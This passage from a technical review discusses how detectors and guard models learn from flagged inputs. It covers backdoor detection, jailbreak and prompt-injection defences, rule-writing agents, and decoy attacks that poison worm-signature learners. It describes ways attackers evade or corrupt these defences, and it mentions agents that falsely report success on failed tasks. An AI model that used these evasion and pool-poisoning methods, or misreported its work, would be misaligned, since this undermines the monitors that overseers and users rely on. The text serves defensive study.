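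Results in other fields also depend on the trigger. *STEP* (2026) reports almost perfect detection of two sounds added to speech recordings. In *IDEA* (2026), which tested AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, STRIP caught 93.7% of inputs with a patch but at most 16.9% with any other kind of trigger.

### Removing neurons from the network

TTBD, the method in *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (Guan, Liang and He, 2023), alters the network instead of the image. It finds likely attacks in a batch of 100 live images and uses them to repair the network.

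For each image, the detector removes neurons that respond strongly to that image but matter little to the batch. It then counts how many of the 100 predictions change. If the image contains the trigger, the removed neurons probably include those that carry the backdoor, so the predictions for the other triggered images change too. The six images with the highest counts become the flagged pool.

The repair uses the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member of a group contributes to a result. Here it is a neuron's average contribution over many random orders of removal:

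φᵢ = E[V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

S is the set of neurons still in place when neuron i is removed, and V measures the network's performance. Guan and colleagues compute each neuron's contribution twice, first with V as the attack success rate on the six flagged images, then with V as accuracy on the whole batch. For the second, they use the contribution's absolute value. They remove the neurons that rank high on the first measure and low on the second.

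Nobody has to label the images, because both calculations use the original network's predictions as labels, including the wrong ones the attacker intended. Ordinary retraining on those wrong labels would strengthen the backdoor, but here they only help to locate the neurons that produce them.

When 10 of the 100 images contained the trigger, the repair cut the average attack success rate over seven backdoors from 88.18% to 2.32%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.31% to 89.67%. When Guan and colleagues picked the images at random, the attack success rate was still 65.23% after the repair, and clean accuracy fell to 83.73%. The repair can tolerate some harmless images in the pool, but it usually fails when triggered images are no more common in the pool than in the traffic.

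The detector needs several attacks in the same batch, because an image scores highly by changing the predictions for other triggered images. It also has to prune and re-test the network for every image, so it suits later review better than instant blocking. It always selects six images, even from a batch with no attacks. If one image in 100 is an attack, at least five of the six are harmless. For attacks this rare, Guan and colleagues combined 20 batches and added a second detector. Attack success fell to 5.70%, but clean accuracy fell by almost 8 points, to 84.50%.

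### Watching for a shift in the stream

A statistical test can compare recent inputs with earlier ones without judging any single input. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, applied one to four guard models, which give each prompt a score for how unsafe it looks. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an equal number from the start of the stream, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

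D = maximum over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

F(x) is the share of scores no higher than x. An alarm sounds when D exceeds a threshold set from harmless streams. The calculation takes little compute because the guard has already produced the scores.

Each test stream switched abruptly from 500 harmless prompts to 300 mostly harmful ones. The monitor detected the change without a false alarm in 86.8% of 800 runs, after an average of about 40 prompts with the smaller window. However, attacks may instead be spread through normal traffic. In a simulation with one guard, the test detected such attacks 80% of the time only when they made up at least 20% of traffic. CUSUM, a test that adds up small deviations, reached the same detection rate when attacks made up 4% of traffic, but only after about 930 prompts. Leong's two experiments on CUSUM's false alarms in mixed traffic gave contradictory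 rates, near 100% in one and 6.6% in the other.

The monitor also relies on attacks changing the scores. Leong used 22 harmful prompts with added text that made one guard score them as safe. That guard's monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because the scores looked like those of ordinary traffic.

An alarm identifies a period but not which prompts in it are attacks. If 20% of the prompts are attacks, a defender who adds every prompt from that period to the pool gets a pool that is 80% harmless prompts. The test is better used to decide when to run a detector that needs more compute.

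### Checking outputs afterwards

A later check can use evidence that didn't exist when the input arrived, such as a harmful answer or a failed task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares two ways to find AI agents that report success on tasks they failed. When each method flagged 10% of runs, a small classifier found 72% of the false reports, while the best language-model judge found 13%. The classifier took about a millisecond per run and the judge about four seconds. But half of the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms.

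GPT-4o mini did better in Leong's tests, flagging 83.7% of 49 adversarial prompts and only 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones. But the vision-language judge in *IDEA* caught 48.1% of attacks that used a pop-up window and at most 2.8% of any other kind. Judges can also fail unnoticed if software records an empty reply as a default score. When Leong limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens (short pieces of text) per reply, none returned a valid score in 100 attempts because their hidden reasoning used up the limit.

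People who flag an input can also supply the correct label, which no statistical test does. But their time is expensive, and users report only the errors they notice and want fixed, so someone who uses sunglasses to pass as another person will not report the mistake.

### How many flagged inputs are attacks

Suppose a share p of live inputs are attacks. The detector catches a share q of them, which is one minus the false negative rate, and has a false positive rate f. The purity of the flagged pool, meaning the share of it that consists of attacks, is:

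purity = pq / (pq + (1 − p)f)

The table illustrates this for 10,000 live inputs, with an assumed catch rate of q = 65% and false positive rate of f = 5%. Disagreement between the two networks catches roughly 65% of inputs with the sunglasses backdoor after offline repair, and *TED-LaST* (2025), a paper on another backdoor detector, calls a 5% false positive rate acceptable in practice.

| Attacks among live inputs | Attacks flagged | Harmless inputs flagged | Purity |
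|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 | 495 | 12% |
| 4% | 260 | 480 | 35% |
| 20% | 1,300 | 400 | 76% |

The detector is the same in every row. NNoculation's main tests used the 20% rate, which is favourable for collecting attacks.

The odds that a flagged input is an attack equal the odds for any live input, p/(1 − p), multiplied by q/f, which is 13 here. For attacks to make up half the pool when p is 1%, q/f would have to be 99, which at the same catch rate requires a false positive rate below 0.7%. Lowering the false positive rate usually improves purity more than raising the catch rate, because q cannot exceed 100%.

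*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a similar hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. Purity, the share of flagged interactions that are attacks, is 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks and 8.3% when 0.1% are. In the second case, cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% raises purity to 47.4%. The paper also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks are likely to be more common. A honeypot, a decoy system that ordinary users have no reason to contact, also receives a higher share of attacks.

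The AUROC, a common measure of detector quality, hides this problem because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. It is the probability that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless input. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of the agents' runs contained attacks, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. *HALLMARK* (2026) found the same problem in language models that check citations. When 2% of entries were false, about 24 of every 25 entries that GPT-5.1 flagged were false alarms.

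### Harmless inputs chosen to be flagged

The formula treats harmless inputs as ordinary traffic, but an attacker can send harmless inputs that resemble attacks. If these decoys make up a share d of the stream and the detector flags a share g of them, purity becomes:

purity = pq / (pq + dg + (1 − p − d)f)

In the earlier case, 4% of inputs were attacks. If another 4% are decoys that the detector flags 90% of the time, the pool receives 260 attacks, 360 decoys and 460 ordinary inputs out of every 10,000 inputs, and its purity falls from 35% to 24%. A decoy is 18 times as likely as an ordinary input to enter the pool.

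The attacker may not need to send any real attacks. Without real attacks, the same decoys would make up 43% of the pool, a larger share than the real attacks had in the earlier case. If the decoys all share a feature, NNoculation could learn that feature as a false trigger.

A false positive rate measured on ordinary traffic is weak evidence about g. In the study of hijacked agents, the detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of harmless runs chosen to be difficult. An attacker who can test inputs against the detector should be able to get an even higher share of harmless inputs flagged.

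### Setting the threshold

A strict threshold makes the pool purer but slower to fill. The next table is also an illustration. It assumes that 1% of live inputs are attacks and that retraining starts at 200 flagged inputs, as in NNoculation.

| Threshold | Catch rate | False positive rate | Live inputs needed | Attacks in the pool of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20% | 0.1% | 66,900 | 134 |
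| Middle | 65% | 5% | 3,570 | 23 |
| Loose | 95% | 20% | 960 | 9 |

With the strict threshold, about 535 attacks would get past the detector before retraining began. The attacks it caught would probably be the most obvious ones, so the next model might learn little about the rest. The loose threshold would start retraining almost 70 times sooner, but over 95% of the inputs in its pool would be harmless.

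The right balance between catching more attacks and keeping the pool pure depends on how the retraining uses the pool. A method that labels every flagged input as an attack needs a purer pool than one that only looks for a shared pattern. TTBD keeps six images when it expects ten attacks, missing some attacks to get a purer pool. *TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar choice for time-series data, treating the 5% of samples with the strongest internal responses as poisoned when 10% were. Both rules rely on a guess about how common attacks are.

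A defender can also use two thresholds, a loose one for blocking or extra checks and a strict one for retraining. Inputs that meet only the loose threshold can go to human reviewers, whose labels make some of them usable for retraining too.

A detector's false positive rate in use may differ from the rate expected when its threshold was set. Lin and colleagues set their threshold using 100 clean images, and their theory caps the false positive rate at about 6%. On one image dataset, the measured rate ranged from 5.9% to 29.6%, depending on how unequal the class sizes were. The cap assumes that the 100 images come from the same distribution as the harmless images the detector later receives.

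### Rare but legitimate users

Many detectors learn what is normal from common inputs, so a legitimate but uncommon input can look like an attack. AdaptiveGuard's distance test directly selects for unusual prompts. STRIP is a partial exception because it flags inputs whose answers are unusually stable. Thresholds make the problem worse because allowing 5% false alarms overall doesn't limit how many fall on one small group.

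One of Leong's guards classified 62% of harmless creative-writing prompts as unsafe. The shift monitor's false-alarm rate also rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless traffic came from several sources, mainly because of creative writing. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample of that traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Suppose creative prompts are 2% of harmless traffic, the guard flags 62% of them, and its overall false positive rate is 5%. Creative prompts then make up about a quarter of the harmless inputs in the pool. If the defender labels the whole pool as attacks, the next guard trains on many examples of fiction marked as harmful. It will probably refuse more creative prompts, which then enter the pool and reinforce the mistake. If writers leave as a result, the defender also loses traffic that might have corrected it.

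The overall figures would barely show this. Even if the new guard refused every creative prompt and nothing else changed, its false positive rate would rise only from 5% to about 5.8%. Defenders therefore need to measure false positives separately for small groups and keep correctly labelled examples from those groups in the training data.

Separate thresholds can help too, and *TED-LaST* sets one for each class of image. But a more lenient threshold for rare inputs also makes attacks that use those inputs easier to miss. Lin and colleagues found that backdoors were easier to plant when the poisoned images came from rare classes and were labelled as a common one.

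## Updating a detector from the attacks it missed

A jailbreak that gets past a guard model makes a useful training example, because the guard's current version misclassifies it. But a guard trained on a single prompt may learn to recognise only its exact wording. To avoid this, Peng and colleagues use proliferation, which means training the guard on machine-written variants of each attack as well as the original.

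### From one jailbreak to a thousand

Their loop, Rapid Response, has five steps.

1. Notice the attack. A later check finds that an answer was harmful, and the defender saves the prompt behind it. In the experiments, a large language model did the checking.
2. Write variants. A second language model receives the saved prompt and a different harmful request. It summarises the strategy of the saved prompt, then writes a new prompt that applies the strategy to the new request. The experiments used 1,000 variants per strategy.
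3. Add harmless queries. The defender mixes in an equal number of ordinary queries from WildChat, a public collection of messages that people sent to ChatGPT.
4. Fine-tune the guard. The guard trains on the mixture once. Its original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small set of added weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA.
5. Reset the threshold. Fine-tuning can shift all of the guard's scores up or down, so the defender moves the blocking threshold until the system refuses the same share of the training queries as before.

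To test the loop, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark from six jailbreak strategies, including hiding a request inside a coding task, encoding it, and building up to it over several turns. They applied every strategy to three separate groups of 100 harmful requests. The first group supplied the observed attacks, and the second tested the guard on the same strategies. The third tested it on altered versions it had never seen, such as a different encoding. The guard was Llama Guard 2, an open model from Meta, which screened prompts for three language models.

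After one observed example of each strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut attack success by an average of 99.6% on the known strategies and 93.6% on the altered ones. The paper reports these as reductions of more than 240-fold and more than 15-fold.

The second of the two figures is a better guide to real use, since attackers change their methods once a defence blocks them. But it probably overstates the guard's performance, because the researchers chose the alterations themselves and nobody adapted the attacks to get past the retrained guard. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may design attacks around it, and Huang and colleagues later did so in *Rapid Poison*.

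### How much the variants help

Most of the benefit came from training on varied examples of each attack strategy. When the guard trained on the single observed example of each strategy, repeated to match the size of the varied training set, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across known and altered strategies. With 1,000 variants per strategy, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time.

Which model wrote the variants mattered less. Peng and colleagues tried models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Going from the weakest to the strongest lowered attack success by about 40%, but some stronger models did worse than weaker ones. A defender with a fixed budget would probably do better generating more variants than paying for the best model.

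Some variants no longer ask for anything harmful. In one example, the model was supposed to write a request for weapon instructions but instead wrote one about building a neighbourhood warning signal from household items. The final training sets contained about 1,000 attacks per strategy, so few of these failures seem to have been removed. The guard therefore trained on some harmless requests labelled as attacks. A second model could check whether each variant is still harmful, which would be a small burden compared with the harm of a wrong label.

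### What happened to harmless queries

The retrained guard refused only slightly more WildChat queries than before. Peng and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 2 had probably not trained on WildChat, so the increase may have been small partly because retraining fitted the guard to that dataset. A service with different users might see more refusals.

The test queries were also easy, because moderation tools had already filtered out inappropriate content. Such tools may remove questions like a nurse's about overdoses or a novelist's about poisons, which a guard retrained on jailbreaks may also wrongly refuse. A low refusal rate on filtered queries is therefore weak evidence of how often the guard would refuse these users.

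### Flagging unfamiliar prompts

Rapid Response needs some later check to notice that an attack worked. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, flag unfamiliar prompts as they arrive instead, using the Mahalanobis distance:

d_c(x) = √((f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c))

Here f(x) is the list of numbers that represents prompt x in the guard's second-to-last layer, and μ_c is the average of those lists over the training prompts in class c (safe or unsafe). The covariance matrix Σ records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. If f(x) were a single number, the formula would give its distance from the average in standard deviations. With many numbers, a difference counts for more in directions where the training prompts vary little.

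AdaptiveGuard computes a prompt's distance to both classes and flags the prompt if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. In the best-performing version, the threshold was the 99th percentile of the distances in the training data. Each flagged prompt then triggers a LoRA update, which takes 0.6 seconds because the guard has only 137 million parameters.

In a test on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, the detector flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 3.5%, although the threshold had let through 99% of the training prompts. More than half of the test prompts were jailbreaks. If jailbreaks made up 1% of traffic, they would make up only about 22% of the flagged pool.

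Yang and colleagues updated the guard only on jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged, leaving out the harmless prompts it had flagged by mistake. In use, such prompts would also trigger updates, and the method includes no reviewer or later check to label them.

When every label was correct, the guard reached its best performance on a new type of jailbreak after a median of two updates, compared with four for versions of Llama Guard updated the same way. It took longer on prompts encoded in Base64 or translated into Zulu.

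### Forgetting after an update

Training on new examples can overwrite what a model learned from old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A guard retrained to block encoded prompts might, for example, get worse at recognising harmful requests in plain English.

Yang and colleagues tested for this with the 954 ordinary prompts, of which 640 were unsafe and 314 safe. "Ordinary" here means written in normal language, without a jailbreak. They measured the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of blocked prompts that are unsafe, with recall R, the share of unsafe prompts that the guard blocks:

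F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

AdaptiveGuard's median F1 was 85% after the updates and had barely changed during training. When the researchers updated all of the guard's weights instead of using LoRA, the median was 80%. They conclude that LoRA preserves more of the guard's earlier knowledge.

The fully retrained guard may have come to block nearly everything, which would be worse than forgetting. It scored an F1 of 80% or very slightly more after learning each of the ten types of jailbreak, and it blocked every jailbreak in the tests. A guard that blocked all 954 prompts would also have an F1 of about 80%, from a precision of 67% and a recall of 100%, if the score refers to the unsafe class. The false positive rate on the 314 safe prompts would show whether the guard blocks those too.

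In another test, Yang and colleagues trained a single guard on all ten types of jailbreak in sequence, testing it on each type straight after the updates on that type. It blocked 100% of the jailbreaks. They take this as evidence that the guard could still block the earlier types, but it shows only that the guard could keep learning new ones. To test for forgetting, they would have needed to rerun every earlier test after the last update.

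### Learning from refused prompts

Many automated jailbreaks work by trial and error. A program sends a prompt, reads the refusal, rewords the prompt and tries again, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) use the refusals to make the next attempt harder.

One defence trains a small model, the rewriter, to reword every prompt before it reaches the main language model. The rewriter first learns to turn disguised harmful requests back into plain ones, which the main model is more likely to refuse. During use, the system treats any prompt that the main model refuses as harmful, and updates the rewriter so that the main model will also refuse similar prompts. It detects refusals by searching the answer for any of 208 stock phrases.

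An attacker who sends hundreds of nearly identical prompts would push these updates in the same direction again and again, until the rewriter was good at stopping that one attack and little else. Kaneko and colleagues therefore weaken the repeated part of each update. They split the gradient g, which gives the direction of the update, into a part g∥ that points the same way as recent updates and a part g⊥ that is new. The rewriter then uses:

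g′ = λg∥ + g⊥

With λ = 0.01, only 1% of the repeated part remains. At each update, the system also replays some of the original harmful and harmless training prompts to limit forgetting.

Without a defence, five automated attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 91–99% of the time, as judged by a Llama Guard model. A rewriter that stayed fixed after its initial training reduced this to 45–62%, and updating the rewriter during use reduced it to 30–36%. Attack success rose by 10.9 percentage points when the repeated part of the gradient was not weakened, but by only 1.1 points when the replayed prompts were removed.

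The main model's answers to harmless prompts also became slightly more predictable from good reference answers than without any defence. The updated rewriter did slightly worse on this measure than the fixed one for all three language models tested. The measure does not count refusals of harmless prompts, which are the likelier danger. If the main model wrongly refuses a question about medication, the system records the question as harmful and trains the rewriter to get similar questions refused. The replayed harmless prompts help prevent this, but only for the kinds of question they include.

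The defence updates only when the model refuses, so a successful jailbreak doesn't update it. Updating on failed attempts helps against an attacker who is still searching for a jailbreak, but learning from an attacker who has already found one requires something like the later check in Rapid Response.

### Writing new rules

A defender can also add rules without changing the detector's weights. Peng and colleagues had a language model write text-matching patterns for the variants from their loop. The patterns cut the success of known strategies more than 15-fold after one example of each, but they were much less effective than the fine-tuned guard against altered strategies.

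*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a more careful version of this approach to AI agents. It defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent will read. The system screens incoming text with fast rules, then with a language model. When an attack gets through, an AI agent studies it and writes a new rule, a second agent reviews the rule, and a program tests it. The rule must match every example of the attack that prompted it and at most one of five harmless samples.

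Five samples are too few to exclude bad rules. If the five are drawn at random, a rule that flags 20% of harmless text still has about a 74% chance of passing. Liang and colleagues added a filter to remove rules that are too broad. In one experiment, 77 attempts at writing rules produced 24 that passed the first test, and the filter rejected 20 of those.

Those four rules reduced the attack success rate on three agents from 77–80% to 38–40%. However, the system had written the rules from half of the 200 attacks used in the test. The success rate fell to almost zero for three of the nine types of attack, but four others still succeeded at least 83% of the time. The remaining two had never worked on these agents, even without a defence.

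A second experiment kept the test attacks separate. When attack types arrived one at a time, the share of unseen attacks that the system detected rose from 16% to 30%, and false positives stayed at 1.6%. All 14 additional detections came from two attack types, and ten were of a type that had never worked on the agents in the first experiment. When the system received all the missed attacks at once, it wrote no usable rules, because no rule could match such a varied set. Grouping similar attacks before writing rules therefore seems essential.

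Adding a rule doesn't change the existing ones, so a growing set of rules avoids the forgetting that retraining can cause. But its false positives can only accumulate unless someone removes old rules. Liang and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they gave an attacker the text of the four rules. With up to five tries per attack, the attacker reworded 38 of 113 blocked attacks so that they got through. After one more round of rule-writing, the detector caught all 38, but its false positive rate rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. The new rule was based on those 38 attacks, so the test does not show whether further rewording would get past it.

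CAITLYN runs at most ten rounds of rule-writing a day, at least an hour apart. This keeps a large number of attacks from driving up costs, but it also gives an attacker at least an hour to use a new rewording.

### An update that blocked harmless pages

Retraining can damage a detector even when nobody has tampered with the training data. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report a clear example in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. They tested web agents (AI systems that use websites on a person's behalf) on pages with malicious pop-ups. Each looked like an ordinary sign-in, verification or permission notice, but its button led to something harmful.

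An existing detector, WARD, missed almost all of these pages, so the researchers fine-tuned it on them. They then measured its false alarms on copies of the pop-up pages with the instruction replaced by a legitimate notice and the harmful link removed. They tested two kinds of agent, one that sees only a screenshot and one that also receives a list of the buttons and fields on the page. The figures are percentages.

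| | Screenshot only, before | Screenshot only, after | With page elements, before | With page elements, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 91.5 | 0 | 87.0 | 0 |
| False alarms on harmless copies | 1.1 | 38.9 | 1.1 | 76.7 |
| False alarms on harmless pop-ups from another benchmark | 0 | 45.6 | 0 | 42.1 |

The update reduced attack success to zero, but the retrained detector also raised many more false alarms on legitimate pop-ups. Attack success alone is not enough to judge the update, because a detector that flagged every pop-up would also have scored zero. The false alarms on the other benchmark show that the problem was not limited to the researchers' own page designs. An agent using this detector would stop work at a large share of the legitimate notices it met. The zero may also overstate how well the detector catches attacks, since it appears to have been trained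 on the same attack pages used to test it.

### Why attacks need matching harmless examples

Zhang and colleagues say their training data consisted of their attack pages, and they do not explain the false alarms. The most likely cause is a lack of harmless pop-ups in the training data. If every pop-up there is malicious, the presence of a pop-up predicts the label as well as any real sign of malice, and training does not penalise the detector for relying on it.

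A small classifier makes this concrete. Suppose it scores a page as

score = b + w₁ × (has a pop-up) + w₂ × (has a malicious instruction)

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. The classifier turns the score into a probability p that the page is an attack, with a score of 0 meaning 50%. All three weights start at 0. In standard training, each example changes b by an amount proportional to (y − p), where y is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless page. It changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount, but only if the page has the feature in question. An attack therefore pushes up the weight of everything on the page, and a harmless page pushes down the weight of everything on it.

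The table shows the scores after one training step, for 100 attacks alone and for the same attacks with 100 harmless pages of two different kinds. The step size is set so that 100 attacks raise each weight by 1.

| Training data | Ordinary page | Harmless pop-up | Malicious pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attacks and ordinary pages | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Attacks and harmless pop-ups | 0 | 0 | 1 |

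Retraining on attacks alone raises every score, even that of a page with no pop-up. Adding ordinary pages to the training data cancels the rise in the bias b, but none of these pages has a pop-up, so the pop-up weight w₁ stays too high and harmless pop-ups still score too high. Adding harmless pop-ups cancels the rise in w₁ as well, so only the weight on the malicious instruction stays raised. These harmless pop-ups are matched negatives, which are harmless examples that share the attack's incidental features but lack the one that makes it harmful.

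Real detectors have millions of weights and start from earlier training, so their scores won't match this table exactly. But the same effect applies to them, so resetting the threshold only partly helps. Using ordinary pages to reset it can undo a general rise in scores, but harmless pop-ups will still score higher than those pages, and the detector may still flag them.

Rapid Response resembles the second row of the table more than the third. Its harmless examples are ordinary queries, whereas its attacks consist largely of role-play, code and encoded text. The two partly match because WildChat includes some coding and fiction. A defender could match them more closely by using proliferation for harmless requests too. For each jailbreak hidden in a coding task, for example, the language model could write a harmless coding task in the same format. A defender can also make harmless examples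 by editing the attacks, as Zhang and colleagues did for their pop-ups, or collect false alarms that human reviewers have corrected. The defender should keep some of these examples out of training and use them to measure false alarms before releasing the update.

Matched negatives work only if the detector's input includes what makes an attack harmful. In a screenshot, a fraudulent sign-in notice may look exactly like a genuine one because they differ only in the address the button links to. A detector trained on screenshots of both could not tell them apart, so it would either miss the attacks or block real sign-ins. More examples would not help unless the detector also received the address.

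## How attackers corrupt the pool of flagged inputs

The web-agent detector came to block harmless pop-ups without an attacker choosing its training data. An attacker can cause similar damage deliberately by sending inputs chosen to be flagged. Researchers first worked out how in the mid-2000s, for programs that wrote filter rules against internet worms. Those programs were simple enough that we can trace an attack through every step and sometimes calculate its effect.

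### How Polygraph wrote worm signatures

An internet worm breaks into a server through a flaw in its software, then sends copies of itself to other machines. A filter can stop a known worm by blocking traffic that matches its signature, a pattern of bytes found in the worm but rarely in ordinary traffic. When Newsome and colleagues published Polygraph in 2005, experts still wrote most signatures by hand, typically hours or days after a worm appeared.

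Polygraph was meant for polymorphic worms, which re-encode themselves for every new victim so that two copies have few bytes in common. The worm needs some of those common bytes to exploit a flaw in its target. For example, one exploit of the Apache web server has to include "GET", "HTTP/1.1" and two "Host:" lines to reach the faulty code, plus two particular bytes that redirect the server to the worm's instructions. Polygraph finds such bytes in four steps.

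1. Sort. A first classifier divides network flows (the data sent over single connections) into a suspicious pool, which is the flagged pool, and an innocuous pool. This classifier is too slow or too inaccurate to block worms by itself.
2. Extract. The learner collects tokens, which are byte strings that occur in enough of the flagged flows.
3. Combine. It builds a signature from the tokens, using the innocuous pool to estimate false positives.
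4. Filter. The network blocks later flows that match the signature.

Polygraph can write three types of signature. A conjunction signature requires every token to be present, and a token-subsequence signature also requires them to be in order. A Bayes signature gives each token a score and blocks a flow when the scores of its tokens add up to more than a threshold:

score = log [P(token | suspicious flow) / P(token | innocuous flow)]

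Three copies of the Apache worm were enough to produce a token-subsequence signature that caught every later copy and matched only 0.0008% of ordinary web requests.

Conjunction and token-subsequence signatures use only tokens that all the flows have in common, so a single harmless flow in the pool could ruin them. Polygraph therefore first clusters the pool. Each flow starts as its own cluster. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose joint signature would match the fewest harmless flows, and stops when every merge would cause too many false positives.

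To test this, Newsome and colleagues mixed five worm flows with up to 50 ordinary requests. The two clustered types of signature always caught the worm, though at the highest noise levels Polygraph also produced some signatures that blocked ordinary traffic. Bayes signatures failed once noise made up more than 80% of the pool, because the worm's tokens then appeared in less than 20% of the flows and the learner ignored tokens that rare.

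### Decoys sent along with the worm

The noise in that test was random. Perdisci and colleagues designed a worm that sends a decoy with every copy of itself. To make the decoy, the worm duplicates itself, shuffles all the bytes except the protocol words, and pastes in a few random strings from the original. It also removes any bytes that the exploit needs, so the decoy can't infect anything. Each decoy therefore shares unusual strings with the worm copy it came from, but not with any other copy.

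Most first classifiers put both the worm and the decoy in the pool. A honeypot stores everything it receives. A classifier that detects port scans, in which a machine tries many addresses in search of servers, stores everything the scanning machine sends. Classifiers based on byte frequencies can't separate the decoy from the worm, because shuffling bytes doesn't change how often each one occurs. A double honeypot is stricter. It lets a real machine become infected and records only what that machine sends out, but this still includes a decoy with each new copy of the worm.

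Suppose the pool contains three copies of the worm, each with its own decoy. The clustering algorithm compares every pair.

| Pair | What the two flows have in common | Innocuous flows that match |
|---|---|---|
| Two worm copies | Protocol words and exploit bytes | About 0.007% |
| A worm copy and its own decoy | Protocol words and random strings from that copy | Practically none |
| A worm copy and another copy's decoy | Protocol words | Many |
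| Two decoys | Protocol words | Many |

The algorithm should merge two worm copies. It instead merges each copy with its own decoy, because the two random five-byte strings they share are even rarer in normal traffic than the exploit bytes, which occurred in 7 of 100,459 innocuous flows. The decoy lacks the exploit bytes, so they drop out of the signature. Adding another worm copy to the pair would leave only the protocol words, and a signature made of those would block too much ordinary traffic. The algorithm therefore rejects that merge and ends with three separate pairs, and none of their signatures would catch a fourth copy.

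Searching all possible groupings might avoid this mistake but would take too much computation. The attack can also fail by chance. Two worm copies sometimes share a random string, which can make their joint signature as rare in normal traffic as the decoy's. The algorithm then has to break a tie and may choose the correct pair.

Bayes signatures don't use clustering, and with one decoy per worm the exploit bytes still appear in half the pool. Five decoys per worm would push them below the 20% cutoff, but Perdisci and colleagues found a method that needs fewer. They took strings that appear in a modest share of normal traffic, such as "Firefox/0.10.1", which was in 12.2% of web requests. They cut each string into overlapping pieces and scattered these through the decoys. "Firefox/0.10.1" gives six pieces of nine characters, and each piece receives its own score. An ordinary request from that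 browser contains all six, and the signature adds their scores as though the pieces were independent evidence of a worm.

One test used pieces of this string and of "shockwave-flash", with one decoy per worm. The highest threshold that still caught the worm also blocked 11.74% of innocuous flows. Any higher threshold let every copy of the worm through.

The next table shows how often the attack prevented a useful signature. Each cell gives the results for two pairs of strings, from 45 and 20 runs respectively. Perdisci and colleagues counted a Bayes signature as useless if it blocked more than 1% of innocuous flows.

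| Signature type | One decoy per worm (50% noise) | Two decoys per worm (67% noise) |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73% / 65% | 89% / 95% |
| Token-subsequence | 60% / 40% | 73% / 90% |
| Bayes | 100% / 90% | 100% / 100% |
| All three at once | 44% / 20% | 62% / 85% |

Perdisci and colleagues conclude that 50% noise can defeat Polygraph most of the time, which is true of Bayes and conjunction signatures taken separately. But at least one of the three signature types still worked in more than half of the runs at that noise level, so a defender who generated all three and could tell which one worked would usually have had a useful signature. At 67% noise, still well below 80%, the attack usually defeated all three. The tests used a reimplementation of Polygraph because its software was not public.

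### Checking that a flagged input is a real attack

Perdisci and colleagues considered filtering out the strings used in the decoys, but they had found about 300 candidate strings in web traffic, and a worm could keep switching between them. Another defence would be to stop the same byte from counting towards two tokens, which would reduce the effect of overlapping pieces. An attacker could still cut several strings into pieces that don't overlap, though this would probably be less effective.

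A more complete solution is to keep decoys out of the pool. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, recommend a sound first classifier, one that never labels a harmless flow as a worm. Dynamic taint analysis comes close to this. It monitors a server as it processes a flow and detects whether the flow exploits the software. A decoy exploits nothing, so it never reaches the pool. The monitoring slows the server considerably, but a defender can run it on a few machines and use the results to train a fast filter for all the others.

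Perdisci and colleagues object that the monitoring methods of the time worked mainly for worms that attack applications, not for those that attack the operating system, such as Sasser. The double honeypot also shows that the check has to cover every flow that enters the pool, because a machine confirmed as infected may also send flows that are not worms.

In Rapid Response, the later check on the language model's answer has the same function. If the check is accurate, a prompt that resembles a jailbreak but gets a harmless answer should not enter the pool.

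### Misleading features in real worm samples

Newsome and colleagues showed that a worm can mislead the learner even when every sample labelled as an attack is a real one. The worm carries byte strings it doesn't need, which the researchers call red herrings. If the signature comes to require these strings, later copies can evade it by leaving some of them out.

In the randomised version of the attack, the attacker picks *a* spurious features, and each copy of the worm includes each feature with probability *p*. A conjunction learner collects *s* samples and requires every feature present in all of them. The expected false negative rate can be derived in four steps.

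1. The chance that one particular spurious feature appears in all *s* samples is p^s.
2. On average, a·p^s spurious features therefore enter the signature.
3. A new copy matches the signature only if it contains all of them, which has probability p^(a·p^s).
4. The false negative rate is the chance that it lacks at least one:

F(s) = 1 − p^(a·p^s)

With a = 400, p = 0.995 and s = 200, the chance that a feature appears in all 200 samples is 0.995^200, or about 0.367, so the signature includes about 147 spurious features. A new copy contains all 147 with probability 0.995^147, or about 0.48. The signature therefore misses about 52% of new copies, even though the learner has seen 200 correctly labelled examples.

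Step 3 uses the average number of features as if it were the exact number. The exact formula is 1 − (1 − p^s(1 − p))^a, which also gives 52% here.

The next table applies the first formula to 400 spurious features and other values of *p* and *s*.

| Worm samples seen | p = 0.900 | p = 0.995 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 85% | 33% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 70% | 30% |
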